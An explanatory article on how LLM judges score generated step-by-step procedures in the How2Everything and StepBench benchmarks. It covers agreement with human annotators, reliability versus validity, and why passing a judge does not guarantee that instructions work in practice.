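# LLM judges of step-by-step procedures: what their scores measure and why they do not guarantee real-world correctness

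## Written procedures, judges and three ways to check them

Language models such as GPT-5 and Claude can write step-by-step instructions for almost any practical task. How-to advice makes up about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations, according to a count cited in *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026). Nobody can try out all of these instructions, so researchers use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to read them and return a verdict without carrying them out. *How2Everything*, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Maryland, is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that works this way. *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, adopted the same judging method.

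The goal of one task in How2Everything is to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment by the legally required route. The task lists the resources, or outside things, that the steps call for: a notary, a notarial document, a letter with a list of contents, and a receipt. It also includes a reference procedure, taken from a web page, as the standard of comparison. This procedure has five steps: prepare a notice to the co-owners with the conditions of sale, have a notary draw up the document, send it to every co-owner and obtain a receipt, wait 30 days in case one of them wants to buy, and only then sell to an outsider.

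The judge failed the plan by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because it omits the 30-day wait, so the sale goes ahead before the co-owners have had their chance to buy. The plan otherwise reads like competent advice. A notary drafts the notice, the seller posts it and keeps the receipt, the notary prepares the sale agreement, and the parties sign. The judge passed the plans by Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5. Neither mentions 30 days, but one has the seller wait for "the statutory waiting period" to expire and the other has the seller wait for refusals or a deadline.

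Chang and colleagues call the missing wait a critical failure. A critical failure is any departure from the reference (a missing step, an added step, a contradiction or extreme vagueness) severe enough to keep a reader from reaching the goal or to make the text useless as instructions. In the apartment case, the goal names no country and the judge is not given a statute, so the 30 days come only from the reference procedure.

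### Why procedures are hard to score

A task usually has more than one correct procedure, and sometimes it has thousands. Geiger, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Spatiotemporal Consistency in Automatically Generated Sewing Instructions*, worked out every valid order for assembling the pieces of 22 garments. On average, skirts had 3.6 valid orders and shirts had 5,017. A scorer that treats one written version as the only right answer will mark down many correct procedures.

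But a single omission can ruin a text that is otherwise fine. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of turning all-purpose flour into cake flour. The reference replaces two tablespoons of flour with cornstarch and then sifts. A plan by the small model Llama 3.1 8B measures the flour, sifts it several times and stores it in an airtight container, but leaves out the cornstarch, so the cook still has all-purpose flour. A useful measure has to detect an omission like this without penalizing most other differences from the reference.

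A computer can check some procedures by running their steps. Chang and colleagues call these executable procedures and contrast them with descriptive ones, which exist only as text until a person acts on them. Instructions for filing taxes or replacing a kitchen faucet are descriptive, because a model cannot carry them out. Testing thousands of such plans would require real settings such as kitchens, workshops and notaries' offices, and nobody has proposed paying for that at the scale of a benchmark.

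### Word overlap and perplexity

Before LLM judges came into use, researchers mostly scored procedures with general-purpose text measures. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a generated text shares with a reference. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms also earn credit. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to a text, here usually the reference procedure.

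Researchers who used these measures on procedures were seldom satisfied with them. In *Goal-Oriented Script Construction*, Lyu, Zhang and Callison-Burch (2021) wrote that the real test is whether a person can follow the steps and accomplish the goal. They considered user studies costly and hard to standardize, so they reported perplexity and BERTScore for instructions in 18 languages. Perplexity ranged from 11 in Spanish to almost 74,000 in Japanese, and was strongly associated with the amount of data, with lower values for languages that had more articles (rank correlation −0.856). BERTScore did not measure whether the steps were in the right order. In the end, they had annotators edit the outputs by hand.

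*Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Planning with Commonsense Prompting* (2022) added human ratings for a related reason, noting that a task may have several correct plans, which the common automatic metrics handle poorly. In *PlaSma* (2023), Faeze Brahman and colleagues measured how well the automatic metric BLEU correlated with human scores for coverage, ordering and overall quality. The correlations were 0.077, 0.059 and 0.056, where 1 would mean perfect correspondence and 0 none.

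The sewing study demonstrates this most clearly. Geiger and colleagues randomly shuffled the steps in 22 sets of generated instructions, which made them impossible to follow. The average BLEU score fell only from 0.127 to 0.126, and BERTScore from 0.881 to 0.878. ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that gives some weight to word order, fell by about 15%. Their own measure, which checks the order in which the pieces are assembled, fell by almost half. But it requires someone to write out the valid assembly orders for each garment as a set of rules, and it works only on instructions in a fixed format, so it can't be used to check a procedure for selling an apartment.

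The same problem arises outside procedures. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a high ROUGE score guarantees shared wording but not accuracy, so a summary with a wrong date can still score well. Chang and colleagues also checked whether their judge merely reproduces perplexity. They ranked successive training snapshots of the same model by both measures. The correlation between the two rankings was above 0.9 for a model with 1 billion parameters, but only 0.233 for one of the models with 32 billion. The judge therefore measures something other than perplexity, although this alone does not show that the judge is right.

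### The judging protocol

Before any judging, Chang and colleagues obtained 351,162 procedures from about 980,000 web pages and set aside 7,000 for testing, 500 for each of 14 topics. In the process, they removed tasks that depend on a named product or a particular screen layout, creative tasks, and lists whose order makes no difference. They also had a model rewrite each goal to be as specific as possible, so that fewer different procedures would satisfy it. The benchmark therefore reduces the problem of many valid procedures partly by leaving out the tasks where that problem is worst.

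The model under test then receives the goal, the resources and the number of steps in the reference, and it must return that many steps, each one short sentence. This restriction is meant to make the outputs of different models comparable, though real users don't supply a step count. Rahmani and colleagues, who use 6,885 procedures from the how-to site wikiHow, give the model only the goal when they ask for a full plan.

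The judge's prompt contains the goal, the reference procedure and the candidate. (The formula in How2Everything also lists the resources, but the printed prompt has no slot for them.) The prompt describes the reference as guaranteed to achieve the goal, adds that other procedures may also achieve it, and instructs the judge to rely on outside knowledge as little as possible. The guarantee is a working assumption, since Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some references contain errors. When they asked GPT-4.1 whether each reference reasonably achieves its goal, it answered yes for 96.6% of them. That leaves roughly 240 of the 7,000 in doubt, though this estimate also depends on a language model's judgment.

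The prompt names eight types of critical failure in three families:

- Contradictions. A step conflicts with a condition in the goal, or departs from a reference step in a way that defeats the goal. In a recipe for lentil dhal, soaking the lentils for 30 minutes counts as a failure because the reference soaks them for eight hours.
- Structural faults. The candidate is inconsistent with itself, incoherent, or so vague that nobody could use it. One plan for a wooden toy cuts five pieces of equal size and then arranges them from largest to smallest.
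- Missing or extraneous actions. An essential step is absent and nothing else implies it, an added step is needless or does harm, or a step repeats an earlier one where the reference has no repetition.

Some of these types are stricter than the definition they are meant to clarify. One of the prompt's examples of a critical failure is a head-lice treatment that repeats the shampooing at the end. A second wash probably wouldn't stop the treatment from working or make the instructions unusable.

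The prompt also lists variations that the judge should accept: differences in wording or level of detail, a different order that leaves the outcome unchanged, harmless extra steps, and omissions that another step compensates for. For example, a meditation guide may tell the reader to sit on a chair when the reference says to sit cross-legged. In an example from Rahmani and colleagues, a plan for checking how long a Linux computer has been running passes although it leaves out an option that only changes the format of the answer. A plan for blurring the background in Zoom fails because it opens the correct menu but then selects a replacement picture. The difference between acceptable and failing wording can be small. According to the prompt, photography instructions may call for a "fast" shutter speed, but calling for an "appropriate value" would be a critical failure.

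The judge returns its reasoning and a list of failures, each with a short description and the relevant step numbers. For Gemini's apartment plan, the list has two entries, the missing wait and the transfer that goes ahead without it, though these are one mistake. A procedure passes if the list is empty and fails otherwise. Chang and colleagues had considered a rule used in grading mathematical proofs and solutions, where the grader looks for the earliest wrong step. They dropped it because their human annotators agreed much more on whether a procedure contained any failure than on where the first one was.

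The pass rate is the share of procedures without a critical failure:

$$\text{Pass rate}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{I}\left[J(g,R,S^{*},\hat{S})=\text{no failure}\right]$$

Here D is the set of test examples and |D| their number. Each example x consists of a goal g, resources R, a reference procedure S\* and a candidate Ŝ. J is the judge's verdict, and the indicator 𝕀 equals 1 if the verdict is "no failure" and 0 otherwise. If 3,500 of 7,000 procedures pass, the pass rate is 50%. StepBench uses the same formula without R and calls the result the valid-plan rate. Because the verdict is binary, a plan failed for one doubtful omission lowers the score as much as a plan that is dangerous throughout. In both benchmarks, the main results come from a distilled judge, a small model trained to reproduce GPT-5's verdicts.

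### Judge, expert review and execution

Chang and colleagues describe their score as "an evaluation proxy rather than a guarantee of real-world correctness". A proxy stands in for something harder to measure. They add that in safety-critical settings the score cannot replace expert review or execution-based verification, the two other ways to check a procedure. In expert review, people qualified in the field assess the procedure. Execution-based verification means carrying it out, in the world, in a simulator or by a program, and observing the result.

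| Way of checking | What it observes | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The text, compared with a goal and a reference procedure | A fraction of a cent per procedure | Errors in the reference; anything that the text and the reference both leave out |
| Expert review | The text, compared with professional knowledge | The time of qualified people in every field covered | Wording that is clear to an expert and not to a beginner; problems that appear only in practice |
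| Execution | What happens when someone or something carries out the steps | Materials, time and sometimes risk, or the building of a simulator | Delayed effects; conditions that differ from those of the trial |

Chang and colleagues put the price of judging all 7,000 test procedures with GPT-5 at about $15, or a fifth of a cent each. They paid $3,600 to have three online annotators label 200 procedures, which is $18 per procedure and more than 8,000 times as much. The annotators were not experts, and the researchers had screened out procedures that require specialized knowledge. The annotators read the same kind of text against the same kind of reference as the judge does, so their labels are a check on the judge but not expert review.

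wikiHow gives some idea of how rare the more expensive checks are. Of the 2,920 articles behind StepBench, Rahmani and colleagues report that 2,806 had a credentialed expert as co-author. A subject expert reviewed the finished article in 658 cases, and wikiHow's staff physically performed the procedure in 59, or 2%. The site has a large readership and an editorial process, and it still tests very little of what it publishes.

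Where a simulator exists, executing a procedure is an easy and precise way to check it. Rahmani and colleagues point to Embodied Agent Interface, a 2024 benchmark that runs a model's action sequences in simulated households and uses the results to find missing, extra and misordered steps. This works because the simulator has a fixed set of objects and actions, which most everyday procedures lack.

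Execution doesn't answer every question either. One of the reference procedures in How2Everything is a daily routine for preventing venous ulcers, a type of leg sore. A person could follow it faithfully for a month and learn almost nothing about whether it prevents them. The apartment sale is similar, since a transfer without the waiting period might go through smoothly and a co-owner might challenge it a year later. In such cases, a doctor or lawyer reading the text may well detect more problems than a single trial would.

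### Terms for measuring a judge

To find out how good a judge is, researchers compare its verdicts with a standard. The standard may be the human majority label (the verdict of most of the annotators on a procedure), an expert's opinion, or the result of carrying out the steps. Suppose that the standard counts 70 of 100 procedures as sound and 30 as flawed, and that a judge gives these invented verdicts:

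| | Sound by the standard | Flawed by the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 63 | 12 |
| Judge fails | 7 | 18 |

A false pass is a procedure that the judge passes even though it fails the standard. There are 12 here, or 40% of the flawed procedures. A false alarm is a sound procedure that the judge fails. There are 7, or 10% of the sound ones. A false pass is usually the more serious error for someone about to follow the instructions.

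Raw agreement is the share of verdicts that match the standard, here 63 plus 18 out of 100, or 81%. This figure overstates the judge's ability, because some matches would occur by chance. A judge that passed everything without reading it would reach 70%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement two raters reach beyond chance by the most they could reach beyond chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives a pass. The judge passes 75% of the procedures and 70% pass under the standard, so chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60. With observed agreement of 0.81, kappa is (0.81 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.53. For the judge that passes everything, kappa is 0. Rahmani and colleagues cite earlier work that found high raw agreement but weak agreement after a correction of this kind.

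Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose but also works with more than two raters and with missing labels, so both benchmarks use it for their three annotators. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to disagreement expected by chance. In the example, that is 1 − 0.19 / 0.401, again about 0.53.

Reliability is how consistently an instrument gives the same result. If a judge reads the same 100 procedures twice and returns the same verdict on 95 of them, its consistency is 95%. Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of what it is said to measure. If people carried out 100 procedures that the judge had passed and only 50 worked, the pass rate would have poor validity as a measure of working instructions, even if the judge gave the same verdicts every time.

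All of the error terms depend on which standard the researcher chooses. Suppose the law where the apartment is requires a 60-day wait, but the reference is based on an outdated web page that says 30 days. The judge would pass a plan with a 30-day wait, and annotators who work from the same reference would probably agree. A local lawyer would count that verdict as a false pass, even though it is correct according to the reference.

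## The view that a judge checked against people can compare models

For most everyday procedures, researchers have neither a lawyer's opinion nor the result of a trial to use as the standard, but they do have people who can read the text. How2Everything and StepBench both rest on the view that if a judge agrees with careful readers about as well as those readers agree with one another, researchers can use it for the limited purpose of ranking models and tracking a model's progress during training.

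Part of the argument for this view is that a judge can replace a human annotator on single verdicts, at a much lower cost, if it agrees with people as often as another person would. It need not match every human label, because two people who read the same plan will sometimes disagree about whether an omission is fatal. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behavior in AI systems, justifies its judge this way. Six annotators and the judge labeled 90 responses. The judge agreed with the annotators in 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), and the annotators' kappa with one another was within 0.05 of the judge's.

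A ranking based on average scores can still be correct when many individual verdicts are wrong, as long as the errors don't favor particular models. If a judge is too strict with every model to the same degree, all of the scores fall and the order stays the same. *AuthTrace* (2026), a benchmark for answering questions about one author's collected writings, depends on this condition. Its main judge's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with a human annotator's, and the disagreements did not systematically favor any system, so the comparison between systems was still valid.

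### A broad set of tasks

A ranking based only on recipes might not hold for car repairs, so the tasks have to cover many subjects. Chang and colleagues started from web pages that an automatic classifier had labeled as tutorials, drawn evenly from the 14 topics, which include food, law, health, religion and industrial work. A little over a third of the pages yielded a usable procedure. The procedures come from 189,000 web domains, and no single site dominates. On health, for example, the most frequent source is wikiHow, with only 370 procedures. They used GPT-4.1 to extract, filter and rewrite the procedures, which cost $5,717.

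With 7,000 test procedures, the random choice of tasks shifts a pass rate by only about one percentage point in either direction. GPT-5 passes on 68.0% of the procedures, Claude 4.5 Opus on 64.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 56.1%, so chance in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain their order. However, a larger test set would not reduce errors that the judge makes consistently.

The results also vary with the tasks, as one would expect. Chang and colleagues analyzed the verdicts on seven models and found that each additional step in the reference reduced the odds of a pass by about 20%, after adjusting for topic, number of resources and length of the text. A longer procedure offers more chances to leave something out. However, the models also had to write more steps for tasks with longer references, so the analysis can't separate the effect of a harder task from that of a longer answer. Results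 also varied by topic. An 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 passed on 60% of the procedures about education and jobs but on only 26% of the industrial ones.

### How well people and judges agree

People did not apply the definition of a critical failure consistently at first. In pilot studies with 300 annotations, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.273. Many annotators either marked every difference from the reference as critical or overlooked indisputable failures because the text read smoothly.

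Chang and colleagues then revised the training. In the final version, annotators worked through five examples of critical failures and six of acceptable variation. They had to click through every step of a plan before answering, and the website did not accept an answer during the first 90 seconds. The researchers set a qualification test and kept the three people who best understood the definition. These three labeled 200 procedures and reached an alpha of 0.593.

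Clearer instructions and stricter selection could both have caused this improvement, and the study does not separate their effects. The figure therefore applies to trained readers who have learned a particular definition. A random visitor to a how-to site might have a different idea of which differences are harmless and which are fatal, as many of the pilot annotators did.

Agreement on the location of the first failure was low, with an alpha of only 0.307. In the apartment sale, two readers might both fail the plan, but one might point to the missing 30-day wait and the other to the step in which the seller signs the transfer too early. The human study therefore gives better support to the judge's overall verdict than to its list of failures.

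The researchers then gave the same 200 procedures to five language models. The models agreed with the human majority label on 76.5% to 83.0% of the procedures, and GPT-5 agreed most often. GPT-5 was about equally accurate on the procedures that the majority had failed (83.7%) and those it had passed (82.4%). By comparison, each annotator's agreement with the other annotators ranged from 84.7% to 88.5%.

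GPT-5 is therefore 1.7 points below the lowest human figure. With only 200 procedures, its result has a margin of error of about five points in either direction, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 is slightly worse than an individual annotator or just as good. Chang and colleagues fairly describe its performance as comparable to that of individual annotators, but the weakest of the five judges was eight points below the lowest annotator. The distilled judge, which produced the main results, agreed with the majority on 80.5% of procedures.

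### A partial replication

In StepBench, a different team partially replicated the earlier test of this method. Rahmani and colleagues kept the definition of a critical failure and most of the prompt, and they also trained a small judge on GPT-5's verdicts and used it for the main results. They used new procedures, new annotators and plans that models had written from the goal alone. Their results can show whether the agreement carries over to new material, but not whether the definition is right, since they kept the same one.

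The team collected 3,637 wikiHow articles in 81 categories and treated each method in an article as a separate procedure, giving 10,305 candidates. GPT-4.1 rejected about a third of these, such as collections of advice, because they did not describe a well-defined task with ordered steps. It then removed steps it classified as unnecessary and corrected any that were out of order. The final 6,885 procedures have a median of four steps.

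Three annotators labeled 200 plans and reached an alpha of 0.612, close to the 0.593 in How2Everything. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 85.5% of the plans (87.1% of the flawed ones and 83.8% of the sound ones). When two annotators agreed with each other, the third agreed with them on 87.2% to 90.5% of plans. GPT-5's figure also includes the plans on which those two disagreed, which are likely to be the hardest, so the comparison is probably a little unfair to GPT-5.

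The two studies agree closely. Trained people reach an alpha of about 0.6 on this question, and GPT-5 comes within a few points of a single annotator. This agreement is reasonable evidence that the result does not depend on one group of annotators or one collection of web pages.

### Judges in other fields

In some other fields, judges do better than this and fall fully within the human range. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models as judges on 1,994 answers to factual questions. The judges and three human experts were given the correct answer and scored how well each response matched it. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801. Twenty-three judges were within one standard deviation of the human average, and another four agreed with the experts more than the experts typically agreed among themselves.

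Han and colleagues first required a judge's scores to correlate highly with the experts', and 36 judges passed. Only 27 of these also passed the test based on kappa. The researchers explain the difference with the example of a judge that scores every answer a little too low. Its scores rise and fall with the experts', so the correlation is high, but they seldom match. Such a judge could still rank models correctly, though it would make all of them look worse than they are.

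In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for more technical work. Their LLM judges assessed whether a proposed formula met scientific requirements, how much of a hidden formula a model had recovered, and whether a model had reproduced a published formula from memory. Five experts labeled 135 items for each of these tasks. Agreement between the judges and the expert majority, measured by kappa, was 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77, all within the range of agreement between pairs of experts.

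But a judge's agreement with people means less when those people disagree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when a user contradicts them. One label sorts what happened to the model's original claim into four categories. The judge's kappa with a human expert was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.54 between two experts. Yet when both experts chose the same category, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. That figure rose to 85.2% when the researchers reduced the four categories to two, whether the model kept its claim or dropped it.

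Judging procedures falls between these cases. The experts in the question-answering study had an alpha of 0.79, well above the 0.6 for procedures, probably because comparing a response with a known answer is easier than deciding whether an omission is fatal. A simple choice between pass and fail helps, as it did in the study of contradicted models. Even so, human readers often disagree on this task, so the verdict of a judge at the human level on any one plan deserves about as much confidence as one reader's.

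### Whether the ranking depends on the judge

Chang and colleagues tested the common worry that a judge will prefer text from its own model family. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and their own distilled judge each score the same outputs from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. The scores differed between judges, but all four ranked the models in the same order.

This is good evidence against strong favoritism, because judges that each put their own family first would have produced different rankings. It doesn't rule out a weaker preference. Claude 4.5 Opus leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points in the distilled judge's scores, so a Gemini judge could give its own family several extra points without changing their order. A preference of that size could reverse the order of two models that are almost equal.

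### Progress during training

The score also rises as models become larger and train for longer. Chang and colleagues scored snapshots from five training runs of Olmo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Training has three phases: pretraining on a very large body of text, midtraining on a smaller, more carefully selected one, and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions. The table gives the pass rate in percent.

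| Model and number of parameters | First snapshot | End of pretraining | After midtraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 0.1 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Olmo 2, 7 billion | 0.1 | 10.4 | 22.3 | 27.4 |
| Olmo 2, 32 billion | 1.8 | 17.7 | 35.5 | 40.6 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 4.1 | 21.6 | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 6.2 | 31.0 | 38.3 | 43.2 |

Within each generation, the larger model scores higher at every stage shown. Scores rise fairly smoothly over training, with a few small reversals. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 fell from 12.3% to 10.9% between two snapshots early in pretraining, and the smallest model lost 0.4 points in post-training. A researcher checking whether a month of training helped can probably rely on a ten-point gain but should be careful with a one-point gain.

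A good measure of procedural skill would show this pattern, since larger and better-trained models do better on most tasks. But a measure of something else that improves with training would also show it, so Chang and colleagues tried to rule out two alternative explanations.

One was formatting, since a model might score higher just by learning to write a tidy list with the right number of steps. In the largest Olmo 3 run, the share of outputs with the wrong number of steps fell from 9.4% to 2.4% between the first two snapshots and stayed at or below that level. The pass rate kept rising long afterwards, so better formatting can't account for most of the gain.

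The other was that a model might repeat a page from memory, since the test procedures come from public web pages. The researchers put a set of source pages into the midtraining data of two Olmo 3 models zero, one, three, six or ten times, then tested the models on 13,500 procedures from these pages. The models clearly learned the pages, as the smaller one's perplexity on them fell from 10.4 without exposure to 1.4 after ten exposures. But the smaller model's pass rate rose only from 14.0% to 17.3% after one exposure and was slightly lower after more. The larger model's pass rate rose from 33.3% to a maximum of 39.4%.

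These gains of 3.3 and 6.1 points are small compared with the differences between small and large models, but not compared with those at the top of the ranking, where fewer than four points separate GPT-5 from Claude 4.5 Opus. If one company's training data included many more of the source pages than another's, that alone might change the order of two closely ranked models.

### Comparison with tasks that need no judge

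As a different kind of check, Rahmani and colleagues made five short diagnostic tasks from each wikiHow procedure, including four with fixed answers that a computer can score. They then compared each model's results on the tasks with its pass rate on full plans.

In the cake-flour procedure, for example, a model might have to choose the missing cornstarch step from four options, or put the four shuffled steps back in order. The wrong options come from other procedures, and some closely resemble the right answer. The researchers created an incorrect step by replacing one step with one from another procedure in the same category.

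| Diagnostic task | What the model does | Best score | Correlation with pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | Chooses the final step from four options | 78.8% | 0.95 |
| Missing step | Chooses the step that fills a gap | 78.2% | 0.85 |
| Incorrect step | Finds the step that does not belong | 71.1% | 0.93 |
| Reordering | Restores the order of shuffled steps | 63.0% | 0.96 |
| Next step | Writes the next step, which the judge then scores | 79.7% | 0.89 |

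The correlations compare two rankings of 14 configurations (12 models, two of them with two settings each). A value of 1 would mean identical rankings. All five correlations stayed above 0.80 when the researchers kept only one configuration per model, and also when they left out the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is some of the best support for using judges to compare models. The judge ranks models in nearly the same order as a reordering test that uses no judge, which would not happen if its verdicts were mostly arbitrary. A developer could therefore use the cheap reordering test for a first estimate of how well a model plans.

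The match between reordering and pass rate is far from exact for some models. GLM-4 9B and Qwen3 4B reorder steps almost equally well, at 38.3% and 38.0%, but their pass rates are 60.6% and 11.2%. Llama 3.1 8B reorders only 16.0% of the procedures correctly but has a pass rate of 53.6%. Reordering is a strict test, because a model gets no credit if it swaps two steps that a person could do in either order.

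### Why the correlation says little about one procedure

A correlation across models compares averages over thousands of procedures. It can be very high even if the two measures are unrelated on individual procedures.

Suppose a strong model correctly reorders the steps of 60 of 100 procedures and writes passing plans for 80, while a weak model reorders 20 and passes on 40. Suppose also that success on one task is unrelated to success on the other within each model. The strong model then passes on 48 of the 60 procedures it ordered correctly and 32 of the 40 it did not, or 80% of each group. If several more models fell on a line between them, the success rates on the two tasks would be almost perfectly correlated across models. But knowing that the strong model ordered the cake-flour steps correctly would not help predict whether its own plan for cake flour passes.

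Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern. They measured how well models' formulas fit real scientific data and, in a separate test on the same problems, how much of a hidden formula the models recovered. The models' average scores on the two measures had a correlation of 0.83 across 14 models, but the correlation across individual tasks for one model, GPT-6, was 0.06.

Rahmani and colleagues likewise caution that their correlations apply only at the level of models. That may be enough for a developer choosing between two models. But someone with a plan for a repair needs to know whether that plan is sound, and they can't determine that from a correlation of 0.96 between model averages.

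### Why two scores based on text cannot confirm success in practice

Both scores also use the same wikiHow text as their standard, which would be a problem even if they agreed on every procedure. The reordering task rewards a model for restoring the article's order, and the judge compares the model's plan with the article's steps.

Suppose the cake-flour article gave the wrong amount of cornstarch. A model that had learned the article's version could still choose the right options and restore the printed order. The judge would probably pass its plan, because the amount would match the reference. Models that knew such articles well would do well on both measures, so the correlation would stay high even if cakes made from their plans failed.

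The high correlation therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the judge and the diagnostic tasks probably measure related kinds of knowledge about how people write procedures. That knowledge is valuable to the extent that the written procedures work. To find out how well they work, researchers would need evidence from outside the text, such as results from people who followed the steps.

### The lower pass rate on procedures from 2026

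The pass rate also depends on which procedures are in the test. Rahmani and colleagues collected 214 procedures from 94 wikiHow articles created in 2026, after the release of 11 of their 12 models. They could not confirm the dates for the twelfth, GPT-5.6 Sol. They compared the new procedures with older ones from the same categories and adjusted for length.

The pass rate for full plans fell by 16.2 points on average, with drops of 2.0 to 22.2 points across all configurations. Qwen3 4B had the smallest drop, but its pass rate started at only 11.2%, so it could not fall much. Scores fell by 8.3 points for reordering and 7.5 points for writing the next step, while the other three tasks changed by less than 1.5 points on average.

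Rahmani and colleagues warn against concluding from the lower scores alone that models had memorized the older articles, because the two sets also differ in how they were made and perhaps in difficulty. The experiment with Olmo gives another reason to doubt that explanation, since repeated exposure to the source pages raised the pass rate by no more than 6.1 points, though the models and procedures were different.

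Another possible cause is that the newer goals are shorter, averaging 7.1 words compared with 10.6. A shorter goal can allow more sensible plans that differ from the reference. But when the researchers matched the two sets by goal length instead of procedure length, the drop grew to 19.7 points. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the older set has just 73 goals of six words or fewer. The cause is still unknown. According to the paper's abstract, the stable results on the comprehension tasks suggest that memorization had limited influence. The appendix is more cautious, saying that the comparison can't rule memorization in or out.

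The models' rankings were fairly stable, even though their scores changed a great deal. The correlation between the old and new rankings ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the task. But the original pass rates overestimated the chance that a model's plan for one of the new procedures would be sound, even by the judge's own standard.

### What the researchers claim and disclaim

Chang and colleagues claim that their benchmark can rank models of very different sizes, show improvement during training and provide a useful signal for training new models. They aimed for a measure stable enough for relative comparisons and did not expect near-perfect agreement between annotators. They also accept that what counts as "critical" is partly subjective when nobody carries out the steps.

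Rahmani and colleagues claim that their diagnostic tasks reveal differences that the pass rate does not show and indicate more cheaply how well a model plans. They acknowledge that wikiHow's editorial checks do not prove its procedures correct, that their judge depends on the quality of the references, and that expert assessments would help identify valid alternatives. Their material is mostly short, everyday tasks in English.

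Neither team claims that a procedure will work because the judge passed it, although readers could easily infer this from the name "valid-plan rate". GPT-5's 68% pass rate in How2Everything means that a judge found no critical failure in 68% of its plans. Neither benchmark has data on how many passing plans would succeed if people followed them.

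## The view that agreement does not show what a score measures

A judge's scores can be reliable without being valid, a distinction that researchers in psychology and education have long made about tests. A judge can even match most human labels by responding to something that usually accompanies a sound plan, such as length.

Suppose a strong model and a weak model each write 50 plans. The strong model's plans are all long, and 42 are sound. The weak model's plans are all short, and 42 are flawed. A judge that passes every long plan and fails every short one agrees with the correct labels on 84 of the 100 plans, about the same rate as GPT-5 in How2Everything. It returns the same verdicts every time and ranks the two models correctly. But it still passes a long plan for the apartment sale after someone deletes the 30-day wait, because the plan is still long.

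Nothing suggests that GPT-5 judges as crudely as this. The point is that an agreement figure alone can't rule it out.

### Two tests for a valid judge

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) base an experiment on this argument in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They make one small edit to a text and compare the judge's verdicts before and after. The verdict should stay the same if the edit changes only the wording, but it should change if the edit changes the substance enough to alter the correct verdict. In a plan for cake flour, for example, replacing "sift" with "pass through a sieve" should make no difference, but replacing "cornstarch" with "baking soda" should turn a pass into a fail.

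These two requirements give two numbers:

$$S=\Pr\left[J(x)=J(T_{\text{wording}}\,x)\right],\qquad R=\Pr\left[J(x)\neq J(T_{\text{substance}}\,x)\right]$$

Here x is the original text, T is the edit and J is the judge's verdict. S is the judge's stability and R is its responsiveness. An ideal judge would score 1 on both.

A judge that passes everything has a stability of 1 and a responsiveness of 0, while a judge that reverses its verdict after any edit has a stability of 0 and a responsiveness of 1. Both average 0.5, so a single combined number would hide the difference. Chen and colleagues also prove that any combination of the two values is possible, so high stability implies nothing about responsiveness. They found many earlier studies of whether judges resist irrelevant changes, but none that measured both values for judges of text.

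A judge's strictness complicates the comparison, because the verdict on a text near the boundary between pass and fail changes easily. The researchers therefore asked each judge for a grade instead of a verdict and set the cut-off themselves. They compared the judges at cut-offs where each had a stability of at least 0.90.

### Small edits to scientific claims

The judges in this experiment had to assess whether claims in sentences from scientific writing went beyond their evidence. The researchers used seven types of edits to change the claims. Some widened a claim's scope, for example from "in this basin" to "in all basins". Others made the claim stronger by removing "may", adding "substantially" or dropping the conditions under which the effect was observed. For comparison, the researchers also made edits meant to leave the claim unchanged, such as changes in formatting, formality or the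 order of clauses.

One language model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked them for mistakes. Three people then decided whether each edit changed the correct verdict, because a language model might share the judges' blind spots. They saw both sentences and the evidence but did not know which sentence had been edited. They labeled 478 pairs and agreed with one another in 85% of comparisons. The researchers kept 246 of the 288 edits intended to change the substance and 96 of the 190 intended to change only the wording.

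They then tested seven judges from seven companies.

| Judge | Verdict stays the same when only the wording changes | Verdict changes when the substance changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 90.6% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 95.8% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 24.5% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 97.9% | 16.8% |
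| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% |
| Average | 94.5% | 31.9% |

On average, the judges missed about two of every three changes in substance, and even the best missed 44%. All seven responded more often to a wider scope (38.3% on average) than to a stronger claim (26.2%). They did best when "some" became "all" or a claim was extended to a new field (44.5% each), and worst when a word such as "may" was removed (21.0%). They noticed a missing condition 37.9% of the time, and that edit is the closest to a common fault in procedures, such as a plan that tells the seller to transfer the apartment but no longer says to wait first.

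There are good reasons not to apply the 31.9% directly to procedures. Most of the judges were small, inexpensive models, and GPT-5 was not among them. Replacing cornstarch with baking soda is also a more obvious change than removing "may", and a judge given a reference along with the plan can look for the missing step. Some judges may have noticed a change but lowered the grade too little to cross the cut-off. The paper combines the results from four subject areas, so readers can't tell whether the judges did equally badly in all of them.

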